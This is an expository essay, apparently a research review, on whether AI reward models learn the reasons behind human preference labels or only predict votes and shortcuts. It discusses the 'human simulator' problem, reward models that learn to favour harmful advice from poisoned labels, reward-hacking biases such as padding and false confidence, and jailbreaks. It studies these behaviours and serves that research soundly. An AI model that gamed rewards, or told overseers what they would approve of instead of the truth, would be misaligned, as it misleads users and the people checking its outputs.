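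These were also ratings of single items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

Other work finds that annotators who disagree often have reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) categorized the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets and found a wide range of sensible ones, including different tastes in style, missed errors, and different views of how much an error mattered.

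Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied two datasets, each labelled by four annotators who had to explain their decisions. In one, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other they rated how closely two questions or statements matched in meaning. The researchers turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers, removed much of what came from the sentences being labelled, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator.

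On the first dataset, the classifier identified the annotator from a single explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Some of this accuracy came from writing habits such as length, but the classifier could still identify annotators almost perfectly after the researchers removed whatever those habits could predict. The annotators also differed in how they handled uncertainty and statements that left something unspecified.

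Some of these differences persisted when annotators chose the same label. Chen and colleagues trained small models to imitate one annotator's explanations rather than those of others who had given the same label. For one model, Qwen3-4B, a judge then matched the output to the intended person 33% of the time, up from 30% before this extra training. This is a small effect, and an explanation written to justify a label may not describe what led to it. But if two annotators reach the same verdict by different standards, they could disagree on another case, and the label does not show that possibility.

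These results are compatible with those of Ghafouri and colleagues, because a person can have a recognisable way of reasoning and still give unstable answers about particular cases. Together, the two sets of results suggest that preference labels mix verdicts based on good reasons, fleeting reasons or no reasons, which a developer cannot distinguish using the labels alone.

### When predicting the vote would be enough

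How much the missing reasons matter depends on whether annotators are extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence or exercising authority. Coyne argues that their role also affects how a developer should combine their votes.

When annotators are employed to apply the designers' judgement to more cases, a developer can treat their disagreements as noise and keep a single answer. Predicting the pooled verdict is useful here, but it is not the final aim, because designers have no reason to defer to annotators when they think the annotators got a case wrong.

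If the question is whether a statement is true, the majority of annotators can be a good guide, because it becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that annotators judge independently and are right more often than not. The majority can still be wrong, so a model should ideally do more than predict it. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the developer wants to know the distribution of opinion itself. Aggregation alone is then the right aim, as long as the annotators are representative of that community and the developer keeps the share of votes for each answer.

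Aggregation can also be the right aim when annotators have authority, because their decision then counts even for people who think it is wrong. But Coyne argues that annotators have this authority only as a random or representative group, and that the developer probably has to consent to it. A pool that the developer has filtered for agreement with its own staff does not qualify.

Authority is also harder to apply when the assistant receives a request nobody voted on. The developer can predict how the group would have voted, or work out what its earlier decisions imply. The doctrinal paradox shows that those decisions may have no coherent rationale, in which case the two methods may give different answers.

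Coyne matches the roles to tasks. Designers may extend their own preferences about tone, while the public should have authority over whether an assistant takes sides in political controversies. For evidence about facts, he uses the example of whether a model's judgement about a medication dose is correct, which closely resembles the medicine example.

Coyne recommends separate annotation pipelines for separate qualities, with annotators given the role that suits each one. This resembles the way out that List and Pettit describe, which is to vote on the issues first. A developer would then learn that most annotators considered the schedule accurate and most considered it safe, which a single verdict conceals. The developer would still have to decide how much weight each quality gets, and Coyne leaves open whether the designers, evidence or an authoritative group should settle that.

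### Why the conclusion does not follow

Steps 1 to 3 describe the labels and the training loss, but a reward model also receives the request and the replies. Those texts contain most of the facts that annotators react to. The schedule lists the doses and the intervals between them, and pretraining probably included many descriptions of withdrawal. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points to growing evidence that models have much of their competence before later training, including internal signals of whether reasoning is correct. The reward model may therefore predict the votes best by estimating the danger.

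A controlled experiment shows that a model can learn how to weigh considerations from choices alone. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, invented 100 characters, each choosing between products of some kind. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character preferred the product with the higher utility:

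U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value of an attribute, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range, and pᵢ is the weight the character gives that attribute. The researchers never stated the weights in the training data, and they drew them at random, so models could not guess them from common sense. They then trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the characters' choices.

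To find out what the models had learned, the researchers estimated the weights that best explained each model's new choices. The estimates correlated with the true weights at about 0.9 at every model size. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had earlier reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also learned hidden weights from examples of choices.

Steps 1 and 3 hold in this experiment. The labels recorded only choices, and training rewarded the models only for matching those choices, yet the models learned to give each attribute roughly the right weight. However, the task was much easier than preference training because each character had one consistent set of weights and the prompts listed the relevant attributes. Real annotators disagree, and a reward model has to find the relevant facts in ordinary prose.

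An experiment on actual reward models comes closer to those conditions. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two open reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and gave them 1,000 further comparisons from one field, either medicine or finance. In each comparison the label favoured plausible but harmful advice over sound advice. They kept the replies similar in length and in how cautiously they were worded, to make them harder to tell apart by style.

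Before this training, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 never scored the harmful reply higher in the test pairs. After training on medical advice, it did so in 86% of pairs from seven other fields, including law, careers and home safety, and after training on financial advice, it did so in 97%. A different language model had written the test pairs, which makes it less likely that the reward model was recognising one writer's style.

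Puri and Prakash also trained a control model on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both replies were sound and the label favoured the more polite one. It scored the harmful reply higher in only about 10% of test pairs. Harmful labels therefore had a much larger effect than training of the same length on another preference. The effect was more limited on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do with one wish, where the two models trained on harmful labels favoured harmful replies in 17% and 37% of pairs.

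These results count against the idea that a reward model can learn only surface features of the labelled examples. The labels contained no mention of harm, but training on them changed how the model scored harmful advice about unrelated subjects. The results do not show where the distinction came from, since both reward models had already learned from 26 million preference pairs. They also do not show that the distinction concerns harm itself, because a stored majority view of which advice people condemn could carry over to new subjects in much the same way.

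Preference training rewards a model for weighing facts as annotators do, even if the model represents the relevant facts. It could represent a statement as false and still penalise it too little, because the annotators did.

The labels cannot show which kind of model a developer has. Atkinson and colleagues compared pairs of models that had learned the same new character's choices from the same data but had started from different stages of earlier training. Both models in each pair used weights that correlated at 0.9 or more with the true ones. But the parts of the network that drove a model's choices were much more similar to the parts that drove its descriptions of its own preferences in one group than in the other. Preference data similarly don't settle whether a reward model has learned reasons, and the four-step argument wrongly infers from this that it has not.

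## What it would take for a model to represent a reason

Before testing whether a reward model has learned reasons, a researcher needs to know what would count as representing one. Philosophers have drawn the relevant distinctions for people, and most of those distinctions apply to models even if models are not conscious or to blame for what they do.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

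A reason is a fact about a case that counts for or against a response or an action. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give the example of someone choosing between a plane ticket and a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying because they lack a doctor is a reason to donate, while the doctors' average height and eye colour are irrelevant. Reasons also differ in strength, so one can outweigh another.

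Philosophers call such a fact a normative reason, and it counts in favour of the action whether or not anybody notices it. A motivating reason is the consideration that led someone to act. If someone donates because people are dying, their motivating reason matches the normative one. Donating to look good is the same action, but Knoks and Slavkovik would not call it a fitting response.

In the medicine example, the danger of withdrawal is a normative reason to prefer the careful reply. Whatever feature raises the model's score serves as a motivating reason. The model represents the reason, in the relevant sense, if the fact that justifies the higher score also produces it. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), sceptics about artificial moral agents draw the same contrast when they object that current systems act in accordance with reasons but not for them.

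Knoks and Slavkovik report a related complaint that the only justification available for the decisions of a reinforcement-learning agent is "it maximized the reward". That fairly describes why training produced the agent, but it does not establish which facts the agent responds to now, just as an account of someone's upbringing does not establish whether they donated because people were dying.

### Preferences built from properties

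Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2013), in *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice*, gave a formal account of motivating reasons. Economists usually take a person's preferences as given. In this theory preferences depend on which properties of the options are salient to the person, meaning that they affect the person's motivation, and on how the person weighs sets of those properties against each other. If M is the set of salient properties and M(x) is the set of those that option x has, then:

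x is at least as good as y, given M, exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y)

The sign ≥ stands for the weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. Under a mild assumption about which sets M are possible, Dietrich and List proved that preferences take this form whenever they meet two conditions:

- The person is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties.
- If another property becomes salient but neither option has it, the person's preference between those options stays the same.

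In applying this to a reward model, we can treat each reply, together with its prompt, as an option. Suppose the salient properties are "warns of a real danger" and "is encouraging" for one model, and "contains a medical warning" and "is encouraging" for another. Both models give the warning more weight than the encouragement, so both prefer the careful reply.

When the medicine is one that people can safely stop overnight, the careful reply no longer has any salient properties for the model that tracks danger, so that model now prefers the encouraging reply. The model that tracks warnings still prefers the careful reply. The two models weigh their properties in the same way and differ only in which properties are salient.

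The theory ranks whole sets of properties because the effect of one property can depend on the others. Including exact doses may count in favour of a reply to a doctor and against a reply to a worried teenager. A model that gave each property a fixed number of points and added them up could not represent both judgements.

However, the theory places no limit on what the properties can be. Length, a polite tone, or the property "most annotators would choose this" could all be salient. A model that only estimated votes would therefore have reason-based preferences in the formal sense, with popularity as its only motivating reason. The theory describes which properties motivate a model's preferences but doesn't settle whether they justify its verdicts.

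The salient properties are also hard to identify from choices alone, because properties that always occur together explain the choices equally well. Atkinson and colleagues could recover the weights their models had learned because each prompt listed the five attributes that mattered. When replies are in ordinary prose, a tester has to guess which properties might matter and then vary them separately.

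### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Philosophers of free will also change one property at a time to test whether a person responds to reasons. In *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) argued that the control someone needs to be morally responsible is reasons-responsiveness. The process that leads to the action must be able both to recognise reasons and to turn them into choices. To check this, one keeps the process the same, changes the reasons and considers what the person would then do.

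A model can have one of these parts without the other. A reward model's internal activity might distinguish dangerous advice from safe advice without that difference affecting the scores it gives them, perhaps because its annotators seldom noticed the danger.

We must also decide how much responsiveness to require. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) summarises the weak version as requiring an agent to recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and act on it, in at least one alternative scenario. This is so low a standard that Delphi, judged only on its outputs, would have met it with its verdicts on killing a bear, despite its mistake about genocide and jobs.

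Fischer and Ravizza thought that responsibility requires more than this. A person must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, but need only act on them in some scenario. The pattern requirement is the useful one for testing models. If a reward model penalises advice to stop a medicine when the withdrawal effects are moderate, it should penalise the same advice at least as much when they are severe. A model that penalised the advice only when the effects were moderate would meet the weak standard but be useless for judging medical advice.

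### Knowing the verdict without knowing why

A preference label resembles testimony given without reasons, since it records that one reply was judged better but not why. Philosophers have argued about whether people should form moral beliefs on such testimony. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills described Eleanor, who accepts a trustworthy friend's word that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that it is wrong, but Hills argued that she still lacks moral understanding because she does not grasp why.

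Hills treated understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the right conclusion from the relevant facts, and do the same in a similar case. Eleanor could repeat "eating meat is wrong", but she would have little basis for judging whether it is wrong to eat shellfish or wear leather.

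Other philosophers defend moral testimony. People rely on experts for most of what they know, and someone unsure about a moral question may do better by deferring to a wise person than by working it out alone. Verdicts learned from reliable annotators are useful to a developer too. But an assistant constantly receives requests that no annotator has judged, and for those it must be able to get from the facts to the verdict.

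Hills's list also shows which tests suit which models. An ordinary reward model returns only a number and cannot explain it, so researchers can test only whether the score changes as it should when the facts of a case change. A generative reward model can also write an explanation, but it can write a correct one without using it to reach the verdict.

### Four hypotheses about what the model has learned

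When a trained model gives a correct verdict, at least four processes could be responsible:

- **Recall.** The model matches the case to similar cases that people have judged and repeats their verdict.
- **Vote estimation.** The model estimates what most annotators would say about the case, using a stored majority view.
- **Shortcuts.** The model adds up features that accompany preferred responses without making them better, such as length or a cautious tone.
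- **Weighing reasons.** The model identifies the facts that count for and against the response and weighs them.

They make different predictions about four kinds of change to a case.

| | A relevant fact changes | An irrelevant detail changes | The model receives the result of a vote | Most people are wrong about the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Verdict changes only if the new case resembles ones with a different verdict | Verdict may change if the new wording resembles other cases | Little effect, unless similar cases also reported votes | Repeats the verdict on similar cases, which may contain the same mistake |
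| Vote estimation | Verdict changes if people would notice the fact and care about it | Verdict changes only if the detail would sway people | Verdict moves towards the result | Follows the majority |
| Shortcuts | Verdict changes only if a shortcut feature changes too | Verdict changes if the detail adds or removes a shortcut feature | Little effect, unless reported popularity is itself a shortcut | Depends on which response has the shortcut features |
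| Weighing reasons | Verdict changes according to the weight of the fact | No change | Verdict moves only as far as the vote is evidence about the case | Follows the facts |

The most common test changes a relevant fact and checks whether the model's verdict changes with it. Passing is good evidence that the model isn't relying on shortcuts or, if the case is new, on recall. It is almost no evidence that the model isn't estimating annotators' votes, because those votes also depend on the facts. For example, annotators prefer an answer that warns about withdrawal when stopping a medicine is dangerous, but not when it is safe to stop. A model that estimates their votes accurately will change its verdict in the same cases, so the better its estimates, the more it will look like a model that weighs reasons.

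Only cases where the votes and the reasons favour different replies can distinguish these two hypotheses. This can happen when most annotators share a mistaken belief. Suppose most of them believe that stopping a certain medicine suddenly is dangerous, but pharmacologists have shown that it is not. A model that estimates votes would score the reply with the warning higher, while a model that weighs the danger would not.

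Cases in which irrelevant details influence people would also work as a test. In the study *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, annotators marked outputs down for factual errors when the real fault was irrelevance. A model that only predicts annotators' judgements should make the same mistake.

Another test is to tell the model how people voted, but the result can be hard to interpret because a vote can itself be evidence. If most of a large group of doctors preferred one reply, that is evidence about which reply is safer, and a model that weighs reasons should take some account of it. The test works best when the prompt already contains the decisive facts, so that the vote adds nothing. It does not work for a question such as whether a joke would offend a particular community, because the vote is one of the relevant facts.

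Even a well-chosen test case can be ambiguous. If most annotators made the same error throughout the training data, a model that weighs reasons may have learned it too, so following the majority would not prove that the model estimates votes. A factually correct answer that most annotators would reject is more informative, but the model could still be estimating another group's verdict. For example, it could have learned what doctors would say from the large amount of pretraining text written by doctors.

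The comparison has a limit, because a vote estimator that predicts what people would choose if they had all the facts and unlimited time to reflect might always give the same verdicts as a model that weighs reasons. Some philosophers hold that to be right is to be what such people would approve of. The hypothesis in the table, however, is about the verdicts of actual annotators, who are often in a hurry and sometimes mistaken.

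The four processes can also occur together. A model might use recall for common questions and shortcuts for obscure ones. It might also estimate the danger of stopping a medicine as one step in estimating the vote.

### The human simulator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) described the same problem for questions of fact in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. Another network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they can tell what the right answer is.

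Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator answers from what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

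More training data of the same kind would not help, because people label the cases they can understand, and in those cases both reporters agree. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or need a lot of computation. For each, they described a situation in which training could still favour the human simulator. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that a human simulator is possible but give little evidence of how often training would produce one.

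The vote estimator is a human simulator for preferences, and training, if anything, favours it more strongly than it favours a reporter that simulates humans. Developers want the reporter to state the truth and use people's labels as a guide to it. For a reward model, the labels are the target, so a model that weighs reasons correctly gets a higher loss wherever annotators are reliably mistaken. Whether the diamond is in the vault is also a matter of fact, whereas two replies may differ only in style, in which case a direct translator may have nothing to report beyond people's tastes.

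### Moral performance and moral competence

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, February 2026) proposes a way to test for reasons. The paper, by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, which interviewed the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author. Competence also requires that the outputs be based on morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it.

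Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing for competence, one of which they call the facsimile problem. A model may reproduce patterns of moral reasoning from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Standard moral test questions are of little use here because the questions and the commentary on them are probably in that data. Haas and colleagues propose new questions, designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing which answer people want to hear. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a very unusual set of family relationships.

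Another difficulty is that moral verdicts depend on many considerations at once. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest building questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, and checking which substitutions change the verdict. Testers should also repeat each question in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short open reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

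The remaining difficulty is moral pluralism. Norms vary across cultures and areas of life, so tests cannot rely on a single answer key. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without applying any of them consistently. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may need an international effort.

New questions are a good test for recall, and changing irrelevant details is a good test for shortcuts. Neither test rules out a model that only estimates how people would vote, since most people also excuse the surprise party and ignore the day of the week. May told UAB Reporter that a model "producing predictions but not responding to the relevant reasons" would not be competent, but a model that predicts people's judgements well responds to those reasons indirectly. Unusual cases might distinguish a model that represents reasons from one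 that estimates votes, if many people judged those cases hastily and changed their minds on reflection. May believes that current systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) propose similar tests in *Discerning What Matters*. They criticise earlier tests for presenting scenarios with the moral features already picked out, for scoring the verdict instead of the reasoning, and for seldom checking whether a model recognises that it needs more information. The first fault matters a good deal for the medicine example, because a model told that "this medicine causes severe withdrawal effects" doesn't have to identify the relevant feature itself, as it would if a user gave only the medicine's name.

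Kilov and colleagues measure models against the judgement of ethicists. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid any answer key by testing only for coherence. In one of their scenarios, an AI agent detects a chemical leak at a plant whose operator has told it to wait for legal review. They set four conditions:

- Rewording the scenario should leave the verdict alone.
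- As the leak becomes more harmful, the rate of intervention may move in one direction but should not swing back and forth.
- The agent should not act one way in half of identical runs and the other way in the rest.
- It should not choose an option that everyone involved considers worse when a better one is permitted.

None of the nine models tested met these conditions reliably across three scenarios. Such a failure is informative, because a model whose verdict depends on the wording is not weighing the facts consistently. Passing would be weaker evidence, because an accurate vote estimator could also meet all four conditions, at least where people's votes are themselves orderly. Preference training also helps a model to be decisive by turning a modest majority into a near-certain answer, which doesn't require the model to represent reasons.

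### Three standards for an internal representation

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. To show that a model represents the danger of a piece of advice, they can test the evidence against three standards.

**The reason can be read out.** Some pattern in the model's internal activity should differ between dangerous and safe advice, so that a probe (a simple classifier trained on that activity) can tell them apart. This is the weakest standard, because the information may be present without affecting anything the model does, and a probe may succeed by detecting words that are common in dangerous advice.

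**The model uses the representation.** If researchers change the activity that represents a danger, which they call a causal intervention, the score or the reply should change as it would if the danger itself changed. For example, if they suppress the pattern for danger, the model should stop preferring the withdrawal warning, but its judgement of the reply's grammar should stay the same.

**It carries over to new cases.** A pattern found using examples about antidepressants should also appear for dangerous advice about wiring or cleaning products, and should affect the verdict in the same way. Otherwise, the pattern may represent antidepressants rather than danger.

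The standards correspond roughly to the philosophical requirements. A pattern that passes the readout test but fails the intervention test resembles a reason that someone recognises but does not act on. Carrying over to new cases resembles the ability Hills describes to draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

A pattern could meet all three standards and still represent "people would disapprove of this" rather than danger. It would differ between dangerous and safe advice, affect the verdict, and carry over to wiring and cleaning products. To tell which one the pattern represents, researchers need examples in which danger and disapproval don't coincide, such as hazardous advice that most people like and harmless advice that most people condemn.

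If the model has one pattern for danger and another for estimated disapproval, researchers can change one while holding the other fixed. If danger affects the verdict only by changing the estimated disapproval, the model represents the danger but uses it only to predict people's judgement. It would then give the wrong verdict when people overlook the danger.

### Can a trained system respond to norms at all?

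Some philosophers and engineers argue that models trained like current assistants cannot have what this research is looking for. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that a system governed by norms must refuse to trade some boundaries for other gains, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. On this view, preference training prevents both. It compresses every value into a single reward, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any boundary. If accuracy adds 100 points to the reward, a system will sacrifice it for user satisfaction that adds 101.

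The arithmetic depends on satisfaction being able to add 101 points. If everything else together can add at most 50, it can't make up for inaccuracy. Replies of limited length form a finite set, so a single number for each reply can encode any consistent ranking of them, including one that puts every dangerous reply below every safe one. Sarma's argument is stronger when outcomes are uncertain. A 1% chance of losing 100 points lowers the expected reward by one point, so a system that maximised expected reward would accept that risk for a gain of two.

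However, a deployed assistant does not calculate rewards in this way. The reward model shapes the assistant's weights during training and is usually absent when the assistant answers a user. We would therefore have to examine the trained network to learn whether those weights contain anything like a firm boundary. Sarma replies that a trained refusal is only another weighted tendency, and cites jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses to do. Jailbreaks are good evidence that refusals in the affected models depend on wording, but they do not establish that every system trained on a single reward must behave this way.

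Sarma's standard is in any case higher than the one needed here, because most reasons are not absolute boundaries. For example, the danger of withdrawal counts against stopping a medicine, but a severe allergic reaction to the medicine could outweigh it. In Dietrich and List's theory, having reasons consists of weighing one consideration against another. Sarma makes a more relevant point about internal activity when he says that a model can represent a norm without being able to enforce it. This is a good argument for requiring that the model use a representation as well as that researchers be able to read it.

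Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to its actions and whose thoughts have meaning for the agent itself. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and Keshet holds that the same is true of language models. Keshet also argues that their outputs are random draws from probabilities learned from text, and so are not choices. Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on the grounds that they produce those steps by the same mechanism and do not evaluate them "as reasons".

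Even if the conclusion about responsibility is right, we can still ask what the model responds to. The point about sampling matters little here, because the random draw comes after the network has computed its probabilities. If the information that a medicine is dangerous to stop taking raises the probability of a warning from 5% to 95%, that fact guides the output, even though each answer involves chance.

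Keshet also infers that because training rewards predicting text, the model's competence is pattern recognition without a grasp of meaning. Sekatskaya objects that people who argue this way confuse what training rewards with the mechanism that achieves it. The same objection applies to the argument that preference training cannot teach reasons because the labels contain only verdicts.

A thermometer tracks temperature very reliably, but nobody would say that it responds to a reason. To represent danger as a reason, a model has to track it, combine it with the other facts of the case and give it a suitable weight, including in combinations that did not appear in training.

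Sekatskaya thinks current models already respond to reasons in the weak sense. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for someone asked for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel. No fixed rule covers such cases, so the model must work out what honesty or harm means in each. Sekatskaya adds that a system able to respond to a user's reasons could presumably respond to its own.

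That last step is doubtful, and the example fits vote estimation just as well. Annotators have views about how to answer the friend, and a model that predicts those views will produce a tactful compromise. Sekatskaya herself describes preference training as teaching models to find whatever triggers human approval. Her argument gives a reason to think such systems can be responsive, which is enough to answer Keshet and Sarma, but it does not show that a given model is.

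Some sceptics in the wider dispute consider consciousness necessary for moral agency. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that it is not needed for the two capacities that the philosopher John Rawls thought made someone a person in political life: a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They think an AI system without feelings could in principle have both, but they do not believe that current systems do, or that future ones will develop them by accident. Developers would probably have to design for these capacities, which would have to be stable over time rather than last for only one conversation.

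Some researchers would rather build reasons into a system directly. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) object to what they call the flattening problem, in which a single learned policy must both pursue the user's goals and respect moral limits. Their proposed system, GRACE, gives the moral limits to a separate module that reasons with explicit logic. An adviser corrects it case by case, explaining why an action was not permissible and what kind of action it should have taken. A preference comparison does not include such a reason.

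Sarma takes such proposals as an admission that the learned part cannot respond to norms by itself. But a developer could want the separation even if the learned part can. Jahn and colleagues object to a single policy partly because it is opaque and nobody can contest its decisions, and a network that weighed every reason correctly would still have that problem.

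## What drives a reward model's score

To tell whether a reward model's score reflects reasons, researchers have to work out what influences it. Some relate the model's choices to features of the replies, or edit a reply and score it again. Others trace the score back through the layers of the network. Many of their findings concern shortcuts.

### What reward models memorise

If a reward model recalls past verdicts, it should do much better on comparisons that were in its training data than on ones that were not. In July 2026 Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this difference directly. They trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. Their measure of memorisation compares the probability that the model gives to the annotator's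 choice in the two situations:

memorisation = average P(chosen beats rejected) with the pair in training − average P(chosen beats rejected) without it

If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.4 otherwise, memorisation is 0.5. Memorisation is close to zero both for pairs the model gets right either way and for pairs it gets wrong either way, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

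The pairs of replies came from two datasets. PRISM supplied 57,900 pairs from 21 chat models, and users had rated each reply from 1 to 100. Community Alignment supplied 137,000 pairs, all from Llama 3.3 70B, and users had picked the best of four replies. Language models then labelled every reply for 84 features. These included 28 emotions and sentiments, 23 kinds of conversational act, 16 behaviours such as complying or refusing, and nine measures of length and complexity. The rest covered politeness, sycophancy and how human the reply sounded. A small network used the differences between the two replies, plus the datasets' records about users and models, to predict how well the reward model would do on each pair.

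| What the network predicted | Variation explained, PRISM | Variation explained, Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Success on pairs in training | 56% | 63% |
| Success on pairs not in training | 52% | 38% |
| Memorisation | 39% | 33% |

These percentages measure how well the reward model agrees with annotators, not how high it scores a reply. Still, a short list of features, mostly about manner and style, largely predicts which pairs the model will get right.

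The gap between people's ratings of the two replies was one of the best predictors of the model's success on training pairs, but it predicted very little on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model memorises obvious cases, whereas they would like it to handle those with general rules and memorise only difficult exceptions. They suggest that memorising obvious cases is a safe way to lower the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as two scores move apart even after their order is right. On PRISM the effect is partly built in, because the training objective used people's ratings. But it also appeared on Community Alignment, where the training objective did not include the gap and the researchers estimated it from other users' choices.

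People presumably prefer one reply strongly because something makes it much better, such as a warning about a real danger. A model that recognised such things should be most accurate on unseen pairs where people's preferences were strongest. On PRISM, this model was hardly more accurate when preferences were stronger, except where the gap in ratings was extreme.

The strongest predictor of memorisation on PRISM was which chat model had written each reply. The reward model never receives the chat model's name, but it can pick up its style. It scored replies roughly in line with how much people liked the chat models that wrote them. When someone chose a reply from an unpopular chat model over one from a popular one, the reward model usually had to memorise the exception, and it did much worse if it had not seen the pair. This looks like crude vote estimation, since the chat model's general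 popularity stands in for an assessment of the reply.

Community Alignment had only one author, but the model memorised another regularity. Pairs from users with at most a secondary education had unusually high memorisation. These users did not differ from the others in their English or their choice of topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. Such a regularity provides very little information about what makes a reply good.

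The reward model easily ranked replies correctly when people had chosen the one that complied with the request, even if it had not been trained on the pair. It did substantially worse when people had chosen a refusal, and Verhoeven and colleagues infer that it has to memorise refusals one by one. Similarly, it correctly predicted unseen pairs in which the longer or more complex reply had won, but needed training on the particular pair when the shorter one had won. In some of the pairs with the highest memorisation, people had chosen a one-word reply.

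Unlike some other suspected shortcuts, sycophancy made little difference when its three measures were taken together. The reward model did worse on unseen pairs when people had chosen the reply that accepted the user's framing without question, so it had not simply learned to favour such replies.

The researchers built their reward model from a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and trained only about 2% as many parameters as it contains. They repeated a reduced version of the experiments with the 3B model from the same family and found much the same pattern on PRISM, with slightly more memorisation and little improvement on unseen pairs. They do not extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters. The results are also associations, which can't establish that length itself, rather than something correlated with it, affects the score.

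### Editing one property of a reply

A more direct test changes one property of a reply, keeps everything else the same as far as possible, and scores the reply again. In *RewardExplainer* (September 2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained language models to propose explanations for a reward model's choices and tested each explanation in both directions. Suppose the explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to answers broken into ordered steps. Another language model adds steps to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its score, and removes them from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower it.

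The tests covered three open reward models: FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B and RM-Mistral-7B. Explanations from explainers trained on the results of earlier edits passed in both directions 38% to 48% of the time. The rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training, and 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Edits that moved the score up or down at random would pass in both directions at most about a quarter of the time.

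Even the best explanations failed more often than not, yet they correctly predicted which of the two replies had scored higher 82% to 92% of the time. Some of the failures may come from clumsy rewriting. But the difference also suggests that an explanation can fit a reward model's choice very well without identifying what the score depends on. That is a reason to distrust explanations that nobody has tested by editing.

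From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six behaviours that seemed to raise scores without improving the answer:

- padding an answer with restatement
- using more formal or technical wording
- repeating the user's own context back to them
- mentioning neighbouring topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive than the content justifies
- adding a precise-looking margin of uncertainty

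In one example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the plain answer is about 70%. A response showing the last behaviour adds that one can be 80–90% confident of this, though nothing in the question supports that figure.

They then tried to remove these biases. They kept each preferred reply, rewrote the rejected one to display one of the behaviours, and trained the reward model to still rank it lower. This raised RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the rewritten replies. They had a clearer advantage on JudgeBiasBench, a second test of bias, where the score rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

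A language model that rewrites a reply may change more than it should. In June 2026 Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, avoided this by making edits with fixed rules. The rules strip out headings and bullet points, shorten redundant passages, delete repeated summaries, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. In answers about mathematics or code they must leave every number intact. The researchers edited only the preferred reply in each pair and measured how far its lead over the rejected reply changed:

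sensitivity = average change in the lead + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference

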